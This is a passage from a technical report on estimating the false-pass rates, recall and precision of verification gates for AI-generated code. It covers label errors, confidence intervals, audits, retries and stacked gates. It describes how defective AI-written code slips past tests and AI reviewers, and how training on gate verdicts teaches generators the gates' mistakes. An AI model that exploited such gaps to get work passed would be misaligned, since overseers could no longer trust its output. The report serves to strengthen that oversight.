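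I think 23.3% is the more useful figure, although it isn't an estimate of how often the gates would fail in normal use. The new edits were designed to target a weakness the old suite could not test, and real agents may rarely produce such files.

Both results are limited because the same project wrote the tasks, the gates and the programs that made the mechanical edits. A type of defect that nobody there imagined would be missing from all three. Two AI agents that hadn't written the code later found faults in the software that handles the gates' verdicts. For example, a rule required every pass to include a reason, but it checked for an empty reason by calling a method that the verdict object could redefine. No edit to an artifact could have exposed this fault, so a golden suite made only of artifacts needs separate tests for the software that handles verdicts.

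### Labelling the artifacts

A mutation's label can be wrong. One AI agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and called it a defect. The two numbers are equal, so the gate correctly passed the file. In the later test with new edits, the gates initially seemed to pass 21 of 67 defective artifacts. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared all 21 with the tasks' requirements and found that seven weren't defective. One task, for example, required that no test contain a hardcoded pause. The edit emptied the test functions, which removed the pauses, so the file met the requirement.

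The generator's own output has no labels, but a team can label it by running tests that are stronger than the gate. Ma and colleagues took AI-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to the LeetCode website, where 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones failed. Failing a correct test is good evidence of a defect, but passing one is weaker evidence that the code is correct.

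Another option is to have several reviewers judge each artifact independently. In the SWE-Gym study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 1,854 different patches that a small model had written and that had passed the official tests. Neither reviewer saw the tests or the reference fixes. Claude judged 705 patches incorrect and GPT judged 1,088 incorrect, but they agreed on only 656 of these. A team using one reviewer would get a very different suite depending on which model it chose.

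Running a counterexample gives a reviewer's objection some independent support. Zhang and colleagues asked for a script whose output is the same on the original code and the reference fix but different on the disputed patch. Such a script shows that the patch changed behavior the reference fix left alone. For example, one patch to the data library pandas passed every official test but ignored an option called `into`. Of the 656 patches that both models judged incorrect, 484 had a confirmed counterexample, and the researchers counted only these as false positives, which this report calls false passes.

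The 26.1% figure is a share of the passing patches, so it corresponds to one minus precision rather than to a false-pass rate. Another 37.3% remained undetermined. The method detects only changes to behaviour that should have stayed the same, so it would miss a patch that fixes half the problem and breaks nothing else.

Even a counterexample doesn't settle every case, since a different output may be acceptable. In the study, two authors labelled a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Of 15 patches that the procedure had counted as false positives, one author judged 10 incorrect and the other 12. Of 15 patches with a "correct" label, each author judged one incorrect.

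Some disagreements come from the task description. In one SWE-Gym task, the description reported a bug with arrays with no dimensions but illustrated the cause with a plain integer. The models disagreed about whether a correct patch also had to handle integers. A team can reasonably leave such cases out of both halves of a suite, but it should report how many. Cases that reviewers find hard may also be hard for the gate, so a suite of only clear cases can make the gate look better than it is.

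### Tests made from counterexamples

The researchers next turned the counterexamples into new tests. They kept a test only if it rejected the defective patch it came from and accepted the original code, the reference fix and every other passing patch for the task that wasn't a known false positive. After another round of checks, 493 tests remained, covering 143 tasks. These tests rejected 264 of the 484 false positives, or 55%.

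These same false positives supplied the tests, so the figure has the same weakness as the zero in *Bounded Loops*. In a separate sample of 300 passing patches, the procedure found 87 false positives, and the new tests rejected only 25% of them. About half of the 87 were on tasks with no new tests, so the low rate is largely due to limited coverage.

Another 81 tasks had false positives but got no new tests, most often because every passing patch except the reference fix was a false positive. Without a second valid solution, the researchers couldn't check whether a new test was too strict.

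### How label errors distort the rates

Suppose a gate has a true false-pass rate of 1% and a recall of 90%. A team tests it on 1,000 artifacts labeled defective, but 30 of them are actually correct. On average, the gate passes 9.7 of the 970 defective artifacts and 27 of the 30 correct ones. The team counts all 36.7 as false passes and reports a false-pass rate of 3.7%.

In general, if e is the share of "defective" artifacts that are really correct, f the true false-pass rate and r the recall, then:

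measured false-pass rate = (1 − e)f + er

The formula assumes that the gate treats mislabelled artifacts like other correct ones. With the same 3% label error, a perfect gate would have a measured false-pass rate of 3%. The example gate's rate can be measured to within 0.1 percentage points only if no more than about one label in 900 is wrong. If 20% of the labels were wrong, as one of the two human reviewers' verdicts in the SWE-Gym check would imply, the example gate's measured rate would be 18.8%.

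Recall is much less sensitive to label errors than the false-pass rate. If 3% of the artifacts labelled correct were really defective, the gate's measured recall would be 87.3% instead of 90%. The false-pass rate is more sensitive because a good gate passes very few defective artifacts, so even a few correct artifacts mislabelled as defective can outnumber them.

A team can fix most of the problem by reviewing only the 37 or so artifacts that the gate passed, instead of rechecking all 1,000 labels. Removing the 27 correct ones leaves 9.7 false passes among 973 artifacts, a false-pass rate of almost exactly 1%. When Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with their new edits, the measured rate fell from 31.3% to 23.3%.

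Reviewers who want the gate to look good may explain away real false passes. The team can reduce this risk by mixing in some artifacts that the gate rejected, hiding the verdicts, and asking reviewers to judge each artifact only against the requirements.

### Leakage and renewal

A golden suite becomes less informative when a gate's developers see its cases, because they can fix the gate for those cases and leave similar faults in place. A team can avoid this by splitting the suite into a development part and a measurement part. Once a case in the measurement part has guided a repair, it belongs in the development part, where it can still show whether the fault returns.

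Developers can also work from less information. In the system that Lu, Zeng and colleagues built, when a broken version of the reference passed the tests, the AI agent writing the tests learned which requirement the code violated, what triggered the failure and what it looked like, but didn't see the code. This makes it harder to write a test that fits only one example, although the agent still knows which requirements the suite covers.

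If the generator was trained on the suite's tasks and reference solutions, it may reproduce those solutions, and its output on those tasks will no longer represent its ordinary work. An AI reviewer used as the gate may also recognise public solutions. Private code reduces both risks as long as the team keeps it out of training data.

Training a generator on a gate's verdicts can also teach it the gate's mistakes. One SWE-Gym task called for a deprecation warning without specifying its wording, but the test required the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that used the exact sentence passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore favoured patches that matched the sentence. Failures collected before such training may be a poor guide to what the generator produces afterwards.

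Renewing the suite means adding new kinds of defects, not just more cases of the old kinds. Some gates in *Bounded Loops* accepted headings without text, and thousands more emptied files would not have revealed this. A new generator is another reason to collect fresh failures and valid solutions.

A gate can also get worse without any change to its own code. If developers move the files that a check examines, the check may find nothing and pass everything. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect this to be more common than gates becoming too strict, which leads to complaints, but they haven't measured how often either happens. They propose running a fixed set of cases after each change to the codebase and watching for a rise in the false-pass rate.

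A golden suite needs some fixed cases, to detect changes in the gate, and some new ones, to measure the gate on current code. When a team replaces cases, it should run the same version of the gate on the old and new suites. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a change in the rates came from the gate or from the suite.

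## Estimating the rates from counts

The example gate passed 10 of 200 defective artifacts, so its estimated false-pass rate is 5%. Another 200 defective artifacts of the same kinds could easily have produced 6 or 15 false passes. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates that allows for this chance variation. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

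The textbook version, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 2.0% to 8.0%. It works badly near 0% and 100%, where a good gate's rates tend to be. For a gate with no observed errors, the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this. For x events among n artifacts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

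(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

With x = 10 and n = 200, the interval is (11.92 ± 6.34)/203.84, or 2.7% to 9.0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains that the midpoint is a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%, as if the sample contained about four extra observations, half of them successes. The interval therefore extends further above the observed rate of 5% than below it.

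| Rate | Counts | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-pass rate | 10/200 | 5.0% | 2.7–9.0% |
| Recall | 720/800 | 90.0% | 87.7–91.9% |
| Precision | 720/730 | 98.6% | 97.5–99.3% |
| Escape rate | 10/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

The last two intervals assume that the 1,000 artifacts are a random sample of what the generator submits, which a golden suite usually isn't.

Many teams use a bootstrap instead. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the artifacts, with replacement, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap works for almost any formula, but it is a poor choice for a single rate from a small sample. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the plain bootstrap interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items, compared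 with 96% for the Wilson interval. With 100 items, the figures were 91% and 95%.

### When the gate makes no false passes

If a gate's true false-pass rate is f, the chance that it passes none of n independent defective artifacts is (1 − f)^n. The exact upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is about −f when f is small. By the exact formula, 299 defective artifacts with no false passes support a claim of "under 1%", and 2,995 support a claim of "under 0.1%".

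These are minimum sizes, and a gate whose true false-pass rate is below the target can still fail the test. A gate with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 299 defective artifacts. If it passes one, the team needs 473 artifacts to support the same claim. A team that expects a rate only slightly below its target should plan for a much larger suite.

With x = 0, the Wilson upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates passed 0 of 171 mechanically made defects and 0 of 38 defects written by AI agents. The upper limits are 2.2% and 9.2%, so the rate could be four times as high for the agent-written defects. The exact formula gives 1.7% and 7.6%. These limits are lower mainly because the formula is one-sided. It allows a 5% chance that the true rate is above the bound, while a two-sided 95% interval aims for 2.5% at each end. Reports should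 specify whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided.

A clean result provides very little information about rates far below 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests that try to make AI models produce harmful output, and the same arithmetic applies to gates. A clean run of 520 trials is 77% as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish them.

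Kaur suggests looking for more discriminating tests instead of adding more random ones. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. One failed attack then favors the strong system over the weak one as much as about 4,400 clean random trials favor a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and a team would rarely know them for its own gate. Still, this is a good argument for including defects aimed at suspected weaknesses. The results of such tests shouldn't go into an estimate of how often the gate passes ordinary defects.

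### Precision when the suite differs from production

Golden suites usually contain a larger share of defective artifacts than production does, because a team needs many defective artifacts to measure the false-pass rate. Suppose a suite has 200 correct artifacts, of which the gate passes 180, and 200 defective ones, of which it passes 10. Precision on the suite is 180/190, or 94.7%, with a Wilson interval of 90.6–97.1%. If 20% of production code is defective, the same gate has a precision of 98.6% in production, outside that interval. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for a different mix of correct and defective artifacts.

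The gap can be much larger. In the sample Xu used to test runtime checks, 43% of builds were broken, and a gate that used only the script-error check would have had a precision of 64%. If only 10% of builds were broken, the same recall and false-pass rate would give a precision of 92%.

To estimate precision in production, a team takes recall and the false-pass rate from the suite and combines them with the production share of correct code, using Bayes' rule. All three inputs are uncertain. Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 300 production submissions and find 60 defective. Each bootstrap round then has four steps:

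1. Resample the suite's 200 correct artifacts and calculate recall.
2. Resample its 200 defective artifacts and calculate the false-pass rate.
3. Resample the 300 production labels and calculate the correct share.
4. Put the three results into the formula for precision.

The middle 95% of results from several thousand rounds range from roughly 97.6% to 99.4%. Most of the spread comes from the false-pass rate, because that rate is based on only 10 false passes.

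The bootstrap fails if the suite has no false passes, because every round then gives a precision of 100%. Anglin handles this kind of problem by adding equal numbers of artificial successes and failures to the sample before resampling. A team can also put the upper bound on the false-pass rate into the precision formula. For 0 false passes out of 200, the bound is about 1.5%. If recall is 90% and the correct share is 80%, precision is then at least 99.6%.

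### Recovering the correct share from the pass share

The team may not need to label production code to find its correct share. Let p, r and f again stand for the correct share, recall and the false-pass rate. The share of submissions that passes, a, is then:

a = pr + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives:

p = (a − f)/(r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The example gate passes 73% of submissions, so p = (0.73 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.80. The correction still works when the gate abstains, as long as abstentions stay in the denominators of a, r and f.

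The corrected share can then go into the precision formula. A bootstrap has to use the same resampled r and f in both calculations.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected share. It rests on this approximate variance, where n is the number of production submissions, m₁ the number of correct artifacts in the suite and m₀ the number of defective ones:

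[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

With 1,000 production submissions and the 400-artifact suite, the interval for the correct share is about 75% to 86%. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about recall, and only about 2% from uncertainty about the false-pass rate.

Precision depends mostly on the false-pass rate, so a suite that is ideal for estimating one is a poor choice for estimating the other. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between correct and defective artifacts, which for this gate gives about 317 correct and 83 defective. But even if the gate rejects all 83 defective artifacts, that result can't support a claim that the false-pass rate is under 3%.

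The correction is unstable when r and f are close, because it divides by their difference. Xu's script-error check, used as a gate, has a recall of 95% and a false-pass rate of 73%. If 90% of builds pass, the estimated correct share is 77%. If 91% pass, it is 82%. A one-point error in the pass share therefore changes the estimate by nearly five points, compared with 1.2 points for the example gate. If r equals f, the formula divides by zero, and the gate's verdicts give no information about the correct share.

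The estimate can also fall outside the possible range. It is negative if fewer artifacts pass than the false-pass rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which is reasonable for the reported figure. A team should also keep the original value, because a result far below zero suggests that the suite's rates no longer apply.

Lee and colleagues point out that the correct share in the suite can differ from the share in production without biasing the correction. Recall and the false-pass rate, however, have to be the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong a comparison of two models can be when error rates differ between them. An AI judge graded the models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but a correction that used the same error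 rates for both put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading that model's answers, with a difference between r and f of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the other model. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

These were multiple-choice questions, not code, but a team can easily make the same mistake with a gate by measuring it on one generator's output and using the results to compare two generators.

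### Several artifacts from one task

All these intervals treat artifacts as independent. Artifacts from the same task often aren't, because a gate that overlooks one of the task's requirements will probably pass every artifact that violates it. The usual adjustment divides the number of artifacts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of artifacts per task, and ρ measures how similar the verdicts within a task are. It is 0 if verdicts within a task are no more alike than verdicts from different tasks, and 1 if all artifacts from the same task get the same verdict.

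Suppose the 200 defective artifacts come from 20 tasks, ten from each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 5.5, so the sample gives about as much information as 36 independent artifacts. The interval for the false-pass rate widens from 2.7–9.0% to about 1.3–17%.

Correlations can be higher than that. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation ρ of about 0.9. Its thousands of questions therefore give about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

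This adjustment also raises the upper limits for the zero false-pass counts in *Bounded Loops*. The 171 mechanical defects were three similar edits for each of 57 tasks. If a gate always gave the same verdict on all three, there would be only 57 independent results, and the upper limit would be 6.3% instead of 2.2%. The 38 defects from AI agents covered ten tasks, so in the worst case their limit would be 28% instead of 9.2%. The true correlations are probably lower, but they can't be estimated from a test with no false passes.

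A bootstrap can account for clustering by resampling whole tasks, each with all its artifacts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make a similar adjustment with a formula. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few tasks, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate ρ well. Collecting more tasks is safer than collecting more artifacts per task. A team can apply the rule of three without knowing ρ by using one defective artifact from each of 299 tasks.

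### Gates that change their verdict

An AI reviewer may pass an artifact on one run and reject it on the next. Its false-pass rate is the average probability that it passes a defective artifact on a single run. The team can get a fair estimate of this rate by running the gate once on each artifact, or by averaging several runs per artifact, provided that it still counts artifacts, not runs, when it calculates the interval.

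Repeated runs on the same artifact add little information about the average rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item in a benchmark called VerifyBench ten times. The ten verdicts on an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts, depending on the model and prompt. If a team runs a gate five times on each of 200 defective artifacts and counts 50 passes in the 1,000 runs, it should report a rate of 5% with an interval close to that for 200 artifacts, not 1,000.

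The repeated runs still help show where the passes come from. Fifty passes could come from ten artifacts that the gate misses every time, in which case a developer can look for what those ten have in common. They could also come from 50 artifacts that the gate misses once each, which would mean that its verdicts depend partly on chance.

### Severity

An overall false-pass rate can hide the rate for the most serious defects. Suppose that 20 of the 200 defective artifacts could destroy customers' data and that the gate passed none of these. The Wilson upper limit for such defects is 16%, far above the 9.0% limit for all defects. To show that the gate passes fewer than 1% of them, the team would need to test it on 299 independent defects of that severity and again see none pass.

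A team that adds severe defects to its test suite has to reweight the overall false-pass rate to match the mix of defects in production. Suppose a suite has 300 severe defects, of which the gate passes 1%, and 300 minor ones, of which it passes 6%. The suite's overall rate is 3.5%. If only 10% of the defects in production are severe, the rate there is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.5%.

The team should decide on the severity groups before it sees any verdicts. If it splits the results in enough ways afterwards, some group will look unusually good or bad by chance.

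### Tuning on the cases used for reporting

Choosing a gate's cutoff or prompt on the same cases used to calculate its reported rate makes the gate look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a gate on the same 200 defective artifacts, and every version has a true false-pass rate of 5%. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one version passed five or fewer of the artifacts, for an apparent rate of 2.5% or less. Versions of the same gate tend to make the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller, but it still makes the reported rate too low. Choosing the version on the development part of the suite and then running only that version on the measurement part avoids this bias.

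A confidence interval doesn't correct for tuning on the same cases. In *Bounded Loops*, the upper limit was 2.2% on the cases that had guided the repairs, but the interval was 14.4–35.4% in a later test with fresh edits.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem even if nobody changes the gate. A gate with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of a clean run on 299 defective artifacts. If the team draws a new batch after each failure and tries up to ten times, the chance of at least one clean run is 40%.

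The same applies to a suite that keeps growing while the team watches the bound and stops when it likes the result. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend an "anytime-valid" interval here, which holds at every sample size at once but is much wider. On one set of their data, its upper limit was 19.2%, compared with 6.6% for a similar method that assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

### Following up only the code that passed

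A team that checks only released code can measure precision but not recall or the false-pass rate, however many passes it checks. Suppose it checks all 730 passes in the example and finds 720 correct and 10 defective. It doesn't know how many of the other 270 artifacts were correct. If none were, recall is 100% and the false-pass rate is 10/280, or 3.6%. If all were, recall is 720/990, or 73%, and the false-pass rate is 100%.

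Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Doctors often give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, so they rarely learn about the people the first test missed. Xu cites the standard treatment of the problem, by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Their correction assumes that the decision to verify a case depends on its observed test result and not on its true condition. That fails for a team that relies on complaints, because defective code is far more likely to draw them. The correction also needs some verified cases for every test result. (Xu's skipped checks are the reverse case, in which the labels are complete but the gate's verdicts are missing.)

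### A random audit

A team can meet both conditions by drawing random samples from the passed, rejected and abstained artifacts and labelling them all by the same standard. It can sample the groups at different rates if it weights each audited artifact by its group's size divided by the number audited in that group.

Suppose the example gate handles 10,000 submissions in a month, and reviewers audit 535 of them:

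| Verdict | Submitted | Audited | Weight | Correct in audit | Defective in audit | Estimated correct | Estimated defective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 7,300 | 365 | 20 | 360 | 5 | 7,200 | 100 |
| Reject | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Abstain | 700 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 400 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 535 | | 420 | 115 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Recall is 90% (7,200/8,000), and the false-pass rate is 5% (100/2,000). Without the weights, they would be 86% (360/420) and 4.3% (5/115), because the audit includes a larger share of the abstentions than of the other groups.

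The team can calculate intervals by resampling within each verdict group, applying the weights and recalculating the rates. The interval for recall is roughly 88% to 92%. The false-pass rate is much less certain because it depends on five sampled defective passes, each representing 20. The Wilson interval for 5 of 365 implies between about 43 and 231 defective passes in the month. With the other estimates held fixed, the false-pass rate is between 2% and 11%.

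If the false-pass rate is the priority, extra reviewing time should therefore go mostly to passed artifacts. Even if all 365 audited passes had been correct, the rule of three would give upper bounds of 60 defective passes in the month and a false-pass rate of about 3%.

A golden suite can measure a low false-pass rate with far less labelling than the audit, because the team can include as many defective artifacts as it can collect. The audit shows how the gate handles the code it currently receives. It also gives the share of that code that is correct, which the team can compare with the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A large gap between the two suggests that the suite's artifacts no longer resemble the generator's output.

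The audit needs the exact version of the code that the gate evaluated. If a team kept only the final, repaired version of rejected code, it would be labelling code the gate never rejected, and many of those repaired versions would wrongly count as false rejections.

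## Retries, stacked gates and changing generators

A false-pass rate describes a single submission, but many coding systems let the generator try again after a rejection and release the first attempt that passes. Suppose the generator can't solve a certain task, so every attempt is defective, and the gate passes 5% of such attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

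1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

Suppose a gate has a 5% false-pass rate, its errors are independent, and every attempt the generator submits is defective. The chance that at least one attempt passes is 23% for five attempts, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. With no limit on retries, the system will eventually release defective code.

The 5% may be an average over tasks with very different false-pass rates. If the gate passed every defective attempt on one unsolvable task in 20 and none on the others, the risk would stay at 5% however many retries were allowed. As long as the attempts on each task are independent, an average rate of 5% gives a risk of at most 64% over 20 attempts. But many systems show the generator why the gate rejected its last attempt, so later attempts depend on earlier ones and the risk can be higher than 64%.

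A team can avoid these assumptions by testing the whole loop with its real retry limit and feedback. The team should count the tasks on which the loop released defective code, rather than individual attempts.

### Retries and hard tasks

Independent retries don't change precision on a single task, because each attempt has the same chance of producing correct code that passes and the same chance of producing defective code that passes. Across a set of tasks, precision falls with retries because the tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard.

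*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early study of this problem. Language models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem. The study used the benchmark's original tests as the gate and the much larger HumanEval+ test suite as the ground truth.

They also fitted a simple model to the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The gate passed every correct program and 25% of defective ones. For 1,000 tasks, these figures imply:

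| Attempt | Tasks still open | Correct programs released | Defective programs released | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 | 42% |

After one rejection, 83% of the open tasks are hard. By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. Unlimited retries would raise correct releases from 559 to 716 and defective ones from 110 to 284.

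The best retry limit therefore depends on how much harm a defective release does. If the harm equals the benefit of a correct release, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is ten times the benefit, it shouldn't try at all. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they replayed the real programs. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when computing cost nothing.

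The models are old and the problems are short, so the exact limits won't carry over to current systems. The mechanism should still apply, because it requires only that tasks vary in difficulty and that the gate passes some defects.

Retries also can't turn a weak generator into a strong one. If 85% of a weak generator's passing programs are correct, no number of retries will raise its accuracy to the 90% that a strong generator achieves on its first attempt.

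In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) treat repeated failure as a sign that a task is hard. Their system tries each task in turn and sends failures to the back of the queue. They prove that this solves more tasks for a given number of attempts than finishing one task before starting the next, and extend the result to imperfect gates whose recall is higher than their false-pass rate. The queue delays risky retries on hard tasks but doesn't prevent them, so the system still needs a retry limit.

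Retries reduce the harm from false rejections. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined an AI reviewer that scored patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, a cutoff of 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected correct patches and nothing replaced them. With four or more attempts, a strict cutoff became the better choice. This comparison treats a defective release and no release as equally bad. A team that worries more about defective releases might want the strict cutoff even with one attempt.

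### Stronger generators and subtler defects

Iyengar also measured how a fixed gate's false-pass rate varies between generators. With HumanEval's original tests as the gate and HumanEval+ as the ground truth, the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The ranking by false-pass rate almost matched the ranking by ability, both across 17 models on this benchmark and across ten models on MBPP+. This is probably because stronger models rarely make the obvious mistakes that basic tests catch, so a larger share of their errors are in unusual cases.

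This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models had more "false positives", because the two papers use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are defective (one minus precision), while Iyengar reports the share of defective programs that pass.

Both can be true at once. Suppose a weak generator is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the gate passes all correct programs. With Iyengar's two false-pass rates, 1,000 submissions would give:

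| Generator | Correct passes | Defective passes | False-pass rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 100 | 13.5 | 1.5% | 88.1% |
| Strong | 900 | 31 | 31% | 96.7% |

A program that passes the gate is more likely to be correct if it came from the strong generator, but more than twice as many of the strong generator's defective programs pass for the same number of submissions. A team that measured the gate's false-pass rate on the weak generator and assumed it held for the strong one would expect 1.5 defective passes instead of 31.

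If a gate gives scores, resetting its cutoff for each generator can help. Iyengar compared wrong answers to maths problems from a larger and a smaller Llama model, using 19 scoring models as gates. At a fixed cutoff, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset each cutoff so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine. A test suite has no cutoff to reset, so a team has to improve the tests instead.

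### A release rule for repeated looks

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, propose a rule for systems that revise a program and score it again after each revision. If such a system releases the first program with a good score, it gives wrong programs many chances to get lucky. Their rule instead requires good scores to accumulate:

1. Before deployment, the team collects defective programs that scored well. The researchers' pool had 170 such failures.
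2. When a new program gets a score, the rule counts how many programs in the pool scored at least as high. It adds one to this count and divides by the pool size plus one. The result is a p-value, which is small if few known failures have done as well.
3. The rule converts the p-value into a multiplier, which is above 1 for small p-values and below 1 for large ones.
4. It multiplies the evidence so far, which starts at 1, by this number. It releases the program when the total reaches 1/α, where α is the risk the team accepts. For a 10% risk, the total must reach 10.

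The multipliers are set to average at most 1 on a task the system can't solve. Their running product then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and never gets better than fair odds. However long the gambler plays, the chance of reaching ten dollars is at most 10%.

The rule limits the probability of releasing anything on a task that the generator and gate together can't reliably solve, not the share of released code that is wrong. If 20% of tasks were unsolvable and the rule released code for 77% of the others, a 10% limit would allow about 3% of releases to come from unsolvable tasks. If 60% were unsolvable, it would allow about 16%. Wrong programs released on solvable tasks would add to both percentages.

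Cho and Sun tested the rule on MBPP+ with a small model that wrote ten programs in sequence for each task. The score was the share of 30 visible tests that a program passed, and 70 hidden tests decided whether it was correct. The model never wrote a correct program for 30 of the tasks and wrote at least one for the other 148. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

| Release rule | Releases on 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on 148 solved tasks | Wrong releases on solved tasks |
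|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accumulated evidence, 10% limit | 0 | 114 | 0 |
| Accumulated evidence, 5% limit | 0 | 110 | 1 |
| One p-value of 20% or less | 2 | 147 | 4 |
| Stable, high score | 7 | 138 | 4 |
| Model's own confidence | 23 | 116 | 14 |

The third rule is an ordinary test-suite gate with retries, because only a program that passed all 30 visible tests had a p-value below 20%. It released six defective programs and 143 correct ones. The accumulated-evidence rule with a 10% limit prevented all six defective releases, but also 29 correct ones. It needed about six perfect scores before it released anything, because 24 of the known failures also had perfect scores, so even a perfect score had a p-value of 14.6%.

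Zero releases on 30 unsolved tasks is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the exact 95% upper bound on that risk is 9.5%, just under the 10% limit.

The guarantee also assumes that at every step, whatever has happened before, a new score on an unsolvable task is no more likely to be high than a random score from the pool. This is doubtful when a generator keeps submitting nearly the same program, because the same tests will give it nearly the same score.

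In one of Cho and Sun's own examples, a task about matching patterns in two lists, the model wrote ten wrong programs that each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each attempt raised the accumulated evidence by about 18.5%, and it reached 5.5 after the tenth. The rule correctly released none of the programs, but only because the retry limit ended the run. At the same rate, the evidence would have passed the release threshold of 10 on the 14th attempt.

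Cho and Sun also calculate how small violations of the assumption compound. If the true probabilities differ from the assumed ones by at most ε at each step, and no multiplier exceeds M, the risk over T steps is at most α(1 + Mε)^T. With α = 10%, M = 2 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 14.8% after ten steps. After 100 steps it is above 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

### Several gates in a row

Many teams stack gates, for example a static analyser, a test suite and an AI reviewer, and release only code that passes all of them. Adding a gate can't let through code that the other gates reject, so it can't raise the false-pass rate or recall.

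How far each rate falls depends on how much the gates' errors overlap. Suppose two gates each pass 10 of the same 200 defective artifacts, or 5%. Multiplying the rates gives a combined false-pass rate of 0.25%, which is correct only if the gates err independently on defective code. If six artifacts get past both gates, the combined rate is 3%, 12 times as high. If both gates pass the same ten, the second gate blocks no additional defects.

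False rejections add up in the same way. If five gates each have 90% recall and err independently, their combined recall is 59%. It could be as high as 90% if they all reject the same correct artifacts, or as low as 50% if they all reject different ones.

Gates often miss the same defects because some defects are hard for all of them to detect. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each defective artifact its own probability of passing a gate, ranging from almost zero to almost one. The gates' verdicts are independent for any given artifact but correlated across all artifacts.

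In Han's main example, half the artifacts are correct, every gate passes all of those, and the average false-pass rate is 30%. The correlation between two gates' verdicts on defective artifacts is 0.3. The model then gives:

| Gates | False-pass rate if independent | False-pass rate if correlated | Precision if independent | Precision if correlated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
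| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 99.999% | 98.2% |

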